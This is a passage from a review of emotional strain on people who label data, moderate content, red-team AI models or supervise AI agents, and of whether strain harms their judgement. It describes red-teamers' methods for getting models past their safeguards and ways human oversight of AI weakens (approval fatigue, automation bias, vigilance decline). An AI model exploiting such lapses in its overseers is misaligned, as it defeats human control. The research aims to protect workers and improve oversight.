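# Emotional strain on people who evaluate or supervise AI systems, and its effect on their judgement

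## The work, the kinds of strain and how judgement is measured

AI systems depend on people to sort the examples they learn from, score their answers, try to provoke bad behaviour before release, and monitor them once they are running. Some of this work exposes people to violent or abusive material. Much of the rest is repetitive or rushed, and a good deal of it is waiting for faults that rarely occur. Researchers need different instruments to measure whether such work harms people and whether harmed or tired people judge worse.

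### The jobs

Data labelling, or annotation, means assigning categories to text, images or other data so that developers can train or test an AI system on them. A labeller might mark each of several hundred comments as abusive or harmless. Content moderators decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules and has to come down. Their work can look much the same as labelling on the screen, but their decisions take effect at once. In red-teaming, workers act as attackers and try to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output.

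Many people do more than one of these jobs. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people in paid content work in the summer of 2023. Twenty-five did at least two of labelling, moderation and red-teaming, and only four did red-teaming alone. This overlap makes it hard to trace a symptom to one activity.

Raters score or compare a model's answers. Typically, a rater reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one, and developers then train the model to give the kind of reply that raters preferred. A rater's careless choices can therefore affect how the model later behaves.

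Other people supervise a system while it operates. This human oversight means checking an AI system's output or actions with the power to correct or stop it. The person in the driver's seat of a self-driving test car does this, and so does a doctor who reads a scan alongside software. A newer version of the job is supervising AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human input between them. A programmer may give an agent a task and then spend the next hour approving its requests to run a command or change a file. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how users who face one such request after another fall into "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that oversight degrades the overseer, and support this with earlier research on automation and users' own accounts, but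 they took no measurements of overseers.

### Kinds of strain

Burnout is a lasting response to work stress. *Attention Deficits in Healthcare Workers with Non-Clinical Burnout* lists its usual components as exhaustion, cynicism (a growing distance from the work) and a reduced sense of being effective. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, most often the Maslach Burnout Inventory, in which people report how often they feel, for example, drained by their job. Under one convention, people count as burned out if their exhaustion score is high and at least one of the other two scores is very unfavourable. People who meet these criteria but keep working have "non-clinical" burnout. "Clinical" burnout refers to burnout in patients, which a clinician assesses.

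Emotional exhaustion, the core part of burnout, is the feeling of being drained by the demands of work and unable to recover. Many studies measure only this part, with a few questionnaire items, and a high score does not by itself mean that someone has burnout.

Mental fatigue is a short-term loss of mental capacity after sustained effort, which rest can reverse. Researchers measure it by asking people how tired they feel or by giving them a performance test. In one common test, a light comes on at random intervals of a few seconds for five to ten minutes. The person presses a button each time, and the experimenter looks for slow or missed responses.

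Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms caused by exposure to harm done to others, including through recordings or text. Typical symptoms are recurring unwanted images, avoidance of reminders, and constant alertness. Questionnaires record how often a person has recently had these symptoms. A high score is a warning sign, but a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder requires a clinical assessment, normally an interview.

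Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. Questionnaires can measure it, but it is not a psychiatric diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues suggest that content workers may be vulnerable to it. Some must adopt hostile values for a task, as military interrogators and actors do, and others see distressing things they cannot prevent, as social workers do. Zhang and colleagues drew on these professions because there was so little data on professional content workers. The comparison is therefore a reason to look for moral injury among content workers, but it does not show that moral injury is common among them.

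These conditions can occur together, but grouping them all under "stress" or "fatigue" leads to mistakes, because they have different causes and last for different lengths of time. A half-hour break may end mental fatigue but will do little for burnout. A moderator may have intrusive images of a killing and still apply the rules accurately, while a bored operator may miss an alarm without feeling any distress. An employer who responds by giving the moderator shorter shifts or the operator counselling is probably treating the wrong problem.

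### From working conditions to missed faults

The usual concern about strained reviewers is that working conditions cause strain, strain changes judgement, and changed judgement lets faults through. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

To show that working conditions cause strain, a researcher has to measure the strain and compare people under different conditions, or the same people over time. Jiang, Liu and Gu (2026) took a similar approach in *Autonomous enhancement or emotional depletion?*, surveying 285 finance professionals in China in four stages. Heavier use of AI predicted emotional exhaustion, which predicted withdrawal from work. AI use was also associated with more innovative behaviour, through a stronger sense of self-determination. The questionnaires did not measure whether anyone's decisions were right, so they cannot show whether withdrawal led to worse decisions.

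To test whether strain affects judgement, a study must measure strain and also give the same people a task with known answers. Such evidence is usually thin, because companies that employ reviewers rarely publish error rates, and clinicians who treat reviewers have no access to their work. Whether poor judgement then leads to harm depends on the rest of the organisation. If a second person checks every decision, one reviewer's lapse may cause no harm.

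Poor judgement can also cause strain, or both can have another cause. Poor equipment, for example, can lead to both missed faults and frustration, even if neither causes the other. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats job design as an overlooked condition of good oversight, because people need to understand the system, be able to intervene, and stay willing to do the work attentively. A badly designed job could reduce that willingness long before anyone would score as burned out.

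### Sensitivity and response criterion

A reviewer who misses more harmful outputs at the end of a shift may have become worse at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones, or less willing to flag them. A count of misses alone doesn't show which change occurred. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, provides separate measures for the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies the theory to monitoring AI systems, where the "signal" is a cue that something has gone wrong.

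The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer an impression of how harmful it is. Harmful outputs look worse on average, but some harmless outputs look worse than some harmful ones. The reviewer flags any output that looks worse than a certain level, called the response criterion. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, and it depends on how far apart the impressions of the two groups are.

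Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. H is the hit rate, the share of harmful items that the reviewer flags. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable items that the reviewer flags by mistake. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The first measure, d′ ("d prime"), measures sensitivity. It is 0 for a reviewer who cannot tell the two kinds of item apart and rises as the reviewer improves. The second, c, measures the criterion. It is 0 for a reviewer who leans neither way, positive for one who is reluctant to flag and negative for one who flags readily.

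Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful. A rested reviewer catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Two tired reviewers check the same outputs, and each catches 40 of the harmful ones.

| | Rested | Tired, more reluctant | Tired, less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs caught | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| False flags | 95 | about 40 | 190 |
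| Hit rate (H) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| All decisions correct | 90% | 95% | 80% |

Each tired reviewer misses twice as many harmful outputs as the rested one. The reluctant reviewer can still tell good from bad as well as before, but now demands more evidence before flagging an output. A manager could address this by reminding reviewers how common harmful outputs are, or by reducing the consequences of a false alarm. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists once dealt with differences in criterion by reading all images leniently and then re-examining the positive ones strictly.

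None of this would help the reviewer who has lost sensitivity. If that reviewer got back to 45 catches by flagging more readily, false flags would rise from 190 to roughly 327. Rest, a slower pace or a clearer display might restore the lost sensitivity.

The bottom row of the table shows how overall accuracy can mislead people who manage reviewers. The reluctant reviewer lets twice as much harm through but has the best score of the three, because 950 of the 1,000 outputs are harmless and leaving them alone counts as correct. A company that paid bonuses based on overall accuracy would reward this reviewer.

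The formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread. If that is false, d′ changes when only the criterion has moved. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal spread especially doubtful, and it can't be checked from plain yes-or-no decisions; reviewers would have to grade their confidence on a scale instead. With only 50 harmful items, chance alone could quite easily produce a drop from 45 catches to 40. The formulas also require knowing which items are harmful. Where people dispute the right label, researchers often measure how much annotators agree with one another instead, which is a different quantity.

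### Mackworth's clock and the vigilance decrement

The best-known evidence that monitoring wears people down comes from the Second World War. British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, although they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem in the laboratory, and he published his results in 1948.

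Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the set-up. Participants watched a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white surface like the hand of a clock, one equal step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. One group watched for two hours while also waiting for a telephone message. Another had a second display that showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, where they had been told to expect more signals.

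Detection dropped by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of such research written with tank crews in mind. A break after 30 minutes fully restored performance. The danger-zone briefing made no difference. Waiting for the telephone call made people worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour, urging them to try harder.

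Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have reproduced it many times with other tasks. At least half of the final loss usually occurs within 15 minutes. Shalev concludes that people are not capable of keeping up their performance over long periods. The telephone result fits that conclusion rather badly, since encouragement should not have restored an ability that people had lost.

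Signal detection theory offers an explanation. False alarms also become rarer as a watch goes on, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in many experiments the watchers' sensitivity held steady while their criterion became stricter, perhaps because they learned how rare signals were. Similarly, quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items late in a shift, which Stanislaw and Todorov attribute mostly to a change in criterion. Sensitivity itself seems to fall in very demanding tasks, with faint signals, a fast flow of events or a load on memory. Following an agent's rapid stream of actions while keeping its plan in mind seems to be such a task. However, the experiments mostly used simple changes in lights and sounds, and results for complicated displays conflict. In some studies, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but missed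 signals throughout.

### Automation bias

Well-rested people also miss faults if they rely on the system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, as when a reviewer sees the label "safe" and doesn't read the text. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that this bias is especially likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a supervisor who checks every output will find 99 of those checks pointless, though the remaining one may catch a fault that matters.

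In a related effect called anchoring, people agree with a system more often when they see its answer before forming their own. Experimenters can test for both effects by giving some reviewers deliberately wrong suggestions and comparing their judgements with those of reviewers who get none. Without such a comparison, an investigator who finds that a tired supervisor approved a bad output cannot tell whether tiredness or trust in the system caused the error. Fatigue may well increase reliance on the system, but testing that requires an experiment that varies fatigue.

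### Burnout and performance on cognitive tests

Outside AI work, psychologists have studied whether burned-out people think less well. Gavelin, Domellöf and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive function in clinical burnout*, pooled 17 studies that compared 730 patients with 649 healthy people. The patients did worse on tests of episodic memory (memory for events) by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.57), and on tests of short-term and working memory by the same amount (0.20 to 0.52). A gap of that size is modest. It puts the average patient at about the 36th percentile of healthy people, and the two groups overlap heavily.

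These were patients, while most of the people who review AI output are at work. Fairly little evidence from cognitive tests exists for burnout in general. *Cognitive functioning, sleep quality, and work performance in non-clinical burnout* reports that a 2014 review of the literature from 2005 to 2013 could include only 15 studies. The review found poorer attention, memory and executive function (the ability to plan, switch between tasks and hold back impulses), although individual studies disagree. Self-reports are a poor substitute for cognitive tests, since several studies cited in *Objective cognitive functioning in patients with stress-related disorders* found a weak link or none between the difficulties people reported and their test results. If moderators complain of poor concentration in a survey, their complaints deserve attention for their own sake, but we can't tell from them how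 accurate the moderators' decisions are.

It is also unclear how far burnout causes cognitive problems and how far it results from them. Koutsimani and Montgomery, who tested the same employees three times in *Cognitive functioning in non-clinical burnout*, note that people who find it hard to stay focused or manage their time may be more prone to burnout. Burnout could then weaken those skills further.

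The theory of ego depletion, an older and more popular idea, has weaker support. It holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so resisting one temptation leaves less willpower for the next task. If this applied to reviewers, each hard decision would make the next one sloppier. In the classic experiment, people do two tasks, and the experimenter compares those whose first task demanded self-control with those whose first task was easy. Early studies reported a medium-sized effect. But *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, in which 23 laboratories ran the experiment to a common plan with 2,141 participants, found an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

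The theory's best-known defenders, Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, objected that the chosen task hardly involved self-control and promised a test with better procedures, according to Discover Magazine's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues later ran a larger test with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), they reported a statistically non-significant effect of 0.06 standard deviations. They calculated that the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of the size they had expected. The result was especially damaging to the theory because Vohs had defended it. An exploratory analysis did suggest a larger effect among participants who reported more fatigue.

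The dispute has since reopened, and Dang, Xiao and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025) that the first tasks in earlier studies were too mild. They had 2,078 people in 14 samples spend 30 to 40 minutes looking away from targets that appeared suddenly, then tested whether they could hold back a key press. This time the effect was 0.31 to 0.35 standard deviations and consistent across samples. The task was long, hard and monotonous, which makes it closer to a reviewer's shift than a few minutes of self-restraint. It also means the result fits ordinary mental fatigue at least as well as it fits a store of willpower that single decisions use up.

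## Moderators and data labellers who review disturbing material

### The Sama contract in Nairobi

In late 2021 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hired the outsourcing firm Sama to label violent and sexual text, and the work was done in Nairobi. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-3, had learned from internet text and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. OpenAI needed examples labelled by people to train another AI system to detect such language. About three dozen Sama employees did the labelling, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI later built the detector into ChatGPT.

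*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. All four said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after he read a graphic scene of bestiality that took place in front of a child. The evidence of harm is what workers told a reporter, without symptom scores or diagnoses.

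The workers and the companies disagree about the workload. Three workers said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the figure was 70, and OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and most adults need about four minutes to read 1,000 words. With no breaks, a worker would have just over two minutes per passage at 250 a shift and nearly eight at 70. If the workers' account is right, they would have labelled some passages without reading them in full.

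Perrigo calculated that labellers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, while Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. Junior labellers had a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit and a commission for meeting targets such as accuracy and speed. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover costs such as infrastructure and team leaders.

The four Sama workers were entitled to counselling, but all of them said that sessions did not help and were rare because of pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions. Sama replied that individual and group sessions with licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could have one-to-one counselling and could refuse any task without penalty.

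Sama's contracts with OpenAI ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI and delivered a sample of 1,400. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama says that OpenAI mentioned illegal categories only after the work had begun, and that Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI when its East Africa team objected. OpenAI says there was a miscommunication, and that it did not want such images and did not open them. Four employees told Perrigo that their managers had instead attributed the cancellation to a critical article TIME had just published about Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

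Most of the labellers moved to projects that paid less, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said Sama no longer wanted to expose staff to such content, the labellers replied that "it was a way to provide for our families".

### Targets and bonuses in other countries

Workers elsewhere have described similar conditions. For its report *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), the human rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines between August and October 2024. According to Altiorem's summary of the report, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, 42 of the workers were at contractors for Meta, 24 at contractors for ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and 17 at contractors for OpenAI.

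Workers described insomnia, eye strain, depression, symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts. One had lost 15 kilos in six to eight months. Bonuses could make up 70% of a worker's pay, and some workers lost theirs when they missed a target or took sick leave. Altiorem also mentions supervisors who threatened workers for taking more than an hour and a half of "well-being" breaks in a week. Under such rules, a moderator who needs to stop after a disturbing video may lose pay.

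A moderator in Colombia told Equidem that he had to get through 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, at 7 to 12 seconds each. One of Equidem's investigators quotes him in *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), a commentary for the Institute for Human Rights and Business. The two figures do not quite fit together, since 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes. He may have meant a target for handling each case, with the rest of the shift spent on other things.

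Equidem presented its findings to the companies, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms* (2025) summarises their responses. Meta said it required contractors to provide trained support on site 24 hours a day. Remotasks, a labelling company, cited an anonymous hotline. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, and ByteDance did not respond.

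Equidem gave the workers pseudonyms to protect them from retaliation, which also makes it hard for others to check their accounts. Workers with a grievance are probably more willing to talk to a human rights organisation, although non-disclosure agreements may keep some of them silent. The interviews are good evidence that these conditions exist at several contractors, but they don't show what share of moderators is ill, or whether moderators are ill more often than people in other badly paid jobs with strict targets.

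### How many moderators have symptoms

This requires standard questionnaires and a comparison group. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) used both in *I've Seen Enough*. They are psychologists at the University of Washington, and they say Microsoft, which paid for the research, had no role in its design or analysis.

The first survey covered 166 moderators, recruited by email through a large technology company's contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. These moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material. About two thirds had handled content showing the physical or sexual abuse of children. On average, they had had 13 unwanted memories of such material in the previous two weeks.

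The researchers also recruited 45 people in the Seattle area, of whom 19 were moderators. The other 26 labelled data or did technical and customer support. They did not expect to see distressing content, so the labellers among them had very different work from those in Nairobi. Everyone in Seattle had a clinical interview as well as the questionnaires, and the researchers repeated both three months later.

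| | Moderators abroad (166) | Moderators, Seattle (19) | Comparison workers, Seattle (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | no interviews | 5.3% (one person) | none |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

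"Probable" means that a person scored above a cut-off on the questionnaire. Five of the Seattle moderators scored above the cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one moderator. This may be partly because the questionnaire covers trauma from any time of life, while the interviewers asked specifically about symptoms connected with moderation. Nobody interviewed the moderators abroad, so their rate of 25.9% may also be well above the rate of diagnosable illness. Gauthier and colleagues sometimes give a rate of 47.8% instead, which counts the same 43 people as a share of only the 90 moderators who reported a traumatic event.

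The interviewers also rated the severity of PTSD symptoms, and the Seattle groups differed by d = 1.50. This d (not the d′ of signal detection theory) is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. Researchers usually call a d of 0.8 large. But on a scale from 0 to 80, the moderators averaged 5.61 and the comparison workers 0.04, both far below a clinical level.

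The gap looks so large partly because interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had been through an event that counts as traumatic under the diagnostic rules. Repeated exposure to disturbing material at work counts. All 19 moderators qualified, but only one comparison worker did, with a score of 1. The comparison group's average of 0.04 across 26 people implies that the other 25 counted as zero. On the questionnaire, where about two thirds of the comparison workers reported a traumatic event, the gap works out at roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

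Depression follows a similar pattern. Three moderators and no comparison workers had a current mood disorder, which Gauthier and colleagues report as an eightfold risk, although the difference is only three people. Eleven moderators and seven comparison workers had experienced major depression at some point in their lives, possibly before they took the job. After three months the groups no longer differed on depression, though the interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as worse.

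Gauthier and colleagues also point out that moderators' rates are far above those of the general population, which are at most 8.4% for PTSD and 10.4% for depression in the studies they cite. Those studies used different questionnaires, however, and the comparison workers' rates were also above the general population's. Comparing moderators with these workers, who filled in the same questionnaires, is fairer and gives a smaller difference.

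The Seattle figure of 5 out of 19 moderators is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 51% because the sample is so small. The larger sample abroad narrows the range but does not correct for self-selection. Moderators with symptoms may be more willing to answer a survey on mental health, while those who suffered most may have left the job. Nobody tested the participants before they became moderators, and Gauthier and colleagues say that their study does not show that moderation causes illness.

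Ruth Spence and colleagues at Middlesex University in London had already surveyed moderators with a different questionnaire, the CORE-10, which has ten questions about general distress in the past week. They advertised their survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), through professional networks and social media and asked moderators to pass it on. Of the 213 people who began it, 188 completed the questions on distress.

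Later papers give different figures for the survey's result. Some report moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of moderators, while Gauthier and colleagues report a clinical level of distress in 53%. In the original survey, 34.6% of moderators had moderate to severe distress. Only 6.9% scored in the "healthy" range, and the other 93.1% included people with low or mild distress. The 53% figure is the share who scored above the threshold that separates clinical from non-clinical groups.

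Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the survey at one company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. There, 160 of the roughly 200 moderators answered, so self-selection could have skewed the results much less.

| | Open survey | Single company |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy range | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Low or mild distress | 58.5% | 51.3% |
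| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| At or above the cut-off for depression | 47.6% | 33.75% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Low wellbeing was about as common at the company as in the open survey, but distress was less common. This may be because distressed moderators were more likely to answer the open survey. It could also be because the company's moderators were younger, newer to the job and mostly in Asia, and only 28.7% of them saw distressing content every day. Their own trust and safety managers also sent them the link, which may have made some of them careful about what they admitted. Even so, nearly all the company's moderators answered, and a quarter of those who did reported at least moderate distress.

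### Exposure, workplace culture and coping

Gauthier and colleagues also used regression to look for factors associated with worse symptoms. Regression estimates how strongly one factor is associated with symptoms when the other factors stay the same. A standardised coefficient of 0.5 means people one standard deviation higher on a factor had symptom scores half a standard deviation higher.

Daily hours of exposure to distressing content had little association with PTSD or depression, with coefficients between 0.06 and 0.17, none of them statistically significant. Negative automatic thoughts, such as "I feel like I am up against the world", had the strongest association with symptoms, with coefficients of 0.39 to 0.74. Moderators abroad also had worse symptoms if they were under more stress or coped by avoidance, for instance by drinking or giving up on the problem. So did those who had talked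 to fewer people about their job, which is a reason to worry about non-disclosure agreements.

Workplace culture had a weaker association. Participants rated 13 statements such as "Wellness is part of my company's culture", and those who gave lower ratings had more depression (−0.16 abroad and −0.32 in Seattle) but not significantly more PTSD.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that employers should pay attention to culture and coping as well as the amount of exposure. Employers can change a team's culture, and brief training can help people who cope by avoidance. The researchers still recommend daily limits on exposure. Most of their moderators spent about four hours a day or less on distressing content, probably because employers capped it, so few had very long hours to compare. The researchers think a stronger relationship might appear at longer hours. They also expect similar risks in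 red-teaming, although they studied no red-teamers.

The method may also have hidden some of the effect of exposure, because the same regression controlled for how much distress people felt over intrusive memories of their work. If disturbing material harms people by leaving them with such memories, controlling for that distress removes part of the harm the regression was meant to measure.

The three-month results provide only limited support for the emphasis on culture. Negative thoughts and avoidant coping at the start predicted worse PTSD and depression later, but none of the workplace measures did. The models also seem not to have controlled for people's initial symptoms, so the results may mainly reflect that people who were depressed at the first interview were still depressed at the second. Negative thoughts are part of depression, and a depressed person may judge their employer more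 harshly.

In the Middlesex surveys, which compared people whose exposure differed more, Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content daily scored 4.68 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than once a month (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 8.27). This is compatible with what Gauthier and colleagues found, because the step from rare to daily exposure is large, while the difference between two and four hours a day may be too small to detect in samples of this size.

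The open survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, also found more distress among moderators who were exposed to disturbing material daily. The association was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for whether people had supportive colleagues, heard how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. The researchers see this as evidence that a good working environment protects moderators. It might also mean that the teams with the worst material had the least support, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also acknowledge that feeling bad about breaks could itself be a symptom of distress.

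The evidence for counselling is weaker than the companies' replies to journalists might suggest. In *Content moderator coping strategies*, another survey by Spence's group, moderators who sought support from colleagues were less distressed, but using wellbeing services was not linked to lower distress. Spence and DeMarco say they mostly replicated the earlier results on these services. Middlesex University's press release about their study, *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025), nevertheless credits a dedicated wellbeing service with a real improvement in moderators' mental health. The survey asked moderators whether they thought the service had helped, so this claim may rest on their impressions. The discrepancy may also arise because people who feel worse are more likely to see a counsellor, which could hide a real benefit.

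### Numbness and distrust

Many moderators say that the material eventually stops shocking them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) interviewed moderators who described numbness or desensitisation after the first horror wore off. Desensitisation means reacting less strongly to disturbing material after repeated exposure. Moderators also described desensitisation, cynicism and detachment in a qualitative study, *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023). EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, now lists all three among the risks of the job.

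The work can still affect people who have become numb to the images. Moderators also told the Bureau of disturbed sleep, tremors and greater sensitivity to noise, and those in the qualitative study had intrusive thoughts.

All of this evidence comes from moderators' own descriptions. A researcher could test whether their reactions really weaken by showing new moderators a set of images, showing them the same images a year later, and each time recording their heart rate or asking them to rate each image. The surveys offer only indirect evidence. In the open Middlesex survey, where the average moderator had been in the job for more than four years, people with longer service were no more distressed than newer ones. The longer-serving moderators may have become desensitised, or those who found the work unbearable may already have left.

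The work may also change what moderators believe about other people, but the available studies can't show whether it does. Both Middlesex surveys used a scale of secondary trauma that includes the statement "most people are not trustworthy". In the survey at a single company, moderators with daily exposure scored 8.90 points higher than those who rarely saw distressing content, on a scale from 17 to 85. The scale also includes items about sadness and about keeping work separate from private life, and Spence and DeMarco compared only the total scores, so we don't know whether beliefs differed at all. Gauthier and colleagues treated negative thoughts as a trait that puts a moderator at risk, but months of looking at cruelty could also produce such thoughts. Only a study that began before people took the job could show which came first.

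### Whether anyone measured accuracy

Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor the Middlesex surveys measured whether moderators' decisions were correct, and Perrigo and Equidem had no error rates. The evidence that many moderators are strained is reasonably good, but none of it shows that strained moderators judge worse.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that slower reactions and lower efficiency during moderation could be warning signs of stress. The moderator would receive the warning, and the employer could not link it to a particular person. Their suggestion assumes that strain affects performance, which they did not test.

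Employers have accuracy figures that would help show whether emotional strain affects moderators' judgement. At Sama, senior labellers checked the work of junior ones, and accuracy was one of the targets for commission. The open Middlesex survey cites a press report that companies can expect moderators to classify more than 95% of content correctly. A researcher with access to such audits could compare them with confidential symptom scores, ideally for the same moderators over time. Missed violations and false alarms would need to be counted separately, since overall accuracy can hide a rise in misses.

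It's hard to predict what a study of how this strain affects moderators' judgement would find. A desensitised moderator might need to see something worse before removing it, which would be a change in response criterion. Someone who is constantly on edge might remove too much. Numbness could even help, if it lets a moderator look closely at an image that a newcomer would want to get off the screen. Numbness may also make no difference, since moderators apply written rules and can recognise a beheading without feeling shocked.

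Some wrong decisions would have nothing to do with strain. Perrigo describes a Sama worker who had to label a story in which Batman's companion Robin is raped and later begins to reciprocate. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether this counted as sexual violence, and the document Perrigo saw contains no reply. Even well-rested labellers could easily disagree about how to label that passage.

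## Red-teamers who provoke harmful answers from AI models

Red-teamers have to get an AI model to produce harmful material before they can judge it, often by pretending to be someone who wants it, whereas moderators and labellers judge material that other people have made.

### A red-teaming session

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay by four Microsoft researchers, describes how a red-teamer takes on a persona, such as a harasser or a sex trafficker, invents a plan that this person might use to get past the model's safeguards, and judges the model's answers for harm. A red-teamer might also pose as someone harmless, such as a person with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice, to see whether the model suggests anything dangerous for that person.

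The preparation can be unpleasant too. In *AURA*, Zhang and colleagues' study of content workers, one red-teamer described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk, then going through that language with the rest of the team.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* how their employer Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid 324 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to attack its early models. Each attacker wrote a short plan and began a conversation with the AI assistant. After every message, the assistant offered two answers, and the attacker chose the more harmful one. After about four exchanges, the attacker rated the attack from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful") and started again, usually on a new topic. Each task consisted of five conversations.

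Red-teamers have to think up harms themselves, whereas moderators apply written rules to the material they receive. If the model refuses, the red-teamer has to think harder about how to get the harmful answer. Gillespie and colleagues quote one red-teamer's idea for a motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Unlike moderators, who remove abuse from a platform, red-teamers who do their job well end up with a new piece of abuse on the screen and a written record of how to produce it.

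### Taking part in simulated harm

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call red-teamers' cycle of role-play, documentation and repetition "interactional labor". They argue that it carries risks beyond those of seeing disturbing material, because people who take an active part in something harmful may come to think worse of themselves. In studies they cite, American veterans who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for exposure to violence. Role-play may add another risk, since some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms themselves.

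Pendse and colleagues use a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment to answer the objection that a red-teamer harms nobody and knows that the other party is software. In the virtual version, Slater and colleagues asked people to give electric shocks of rising voltage to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory task. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical and behavioural signs of stress. Even when they communicated with her only through text, their physical stress rose above its baseline, though by less than when they could see and hear her.

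The experiment is good evidence that people can feel stress when they hurt an artificial victim, but weaker evidence for the claim about red-teaming. Red-teamers most often work with text, so many of them are closest to the condition with the milder reactions. In *AURA*, eight of the nine surveyed red-teamers worked with text, although six also worked with images.

The virtual woman was also the victim of what participants did, whereas in many red-teaming sessions the model is more like an accomplice. A red-teamer who asks for bomb-making instructions may get a list of materials, and nobody on the screen suffers. The comparison fits better when a red-teamer torments a chatbot that has a human persona, or coaxes a model into writing a scene of abuse.

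Purpose may matter as well. Participants gave the shocks because a researcher asked them to, while a red-teamer can reason that each harmful answer helps to prevent others. We can't learn from the experiment whether that thought reduces guilt, or infer from a rise in stress during one session how people sleep after six months of such sessions. Their reactions might build up, or they might fade, as many moderators say theirs do.

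The comparison with veterans is more distant still, since the veterans had killed real people.

### What red-teamers reported in *AURA*

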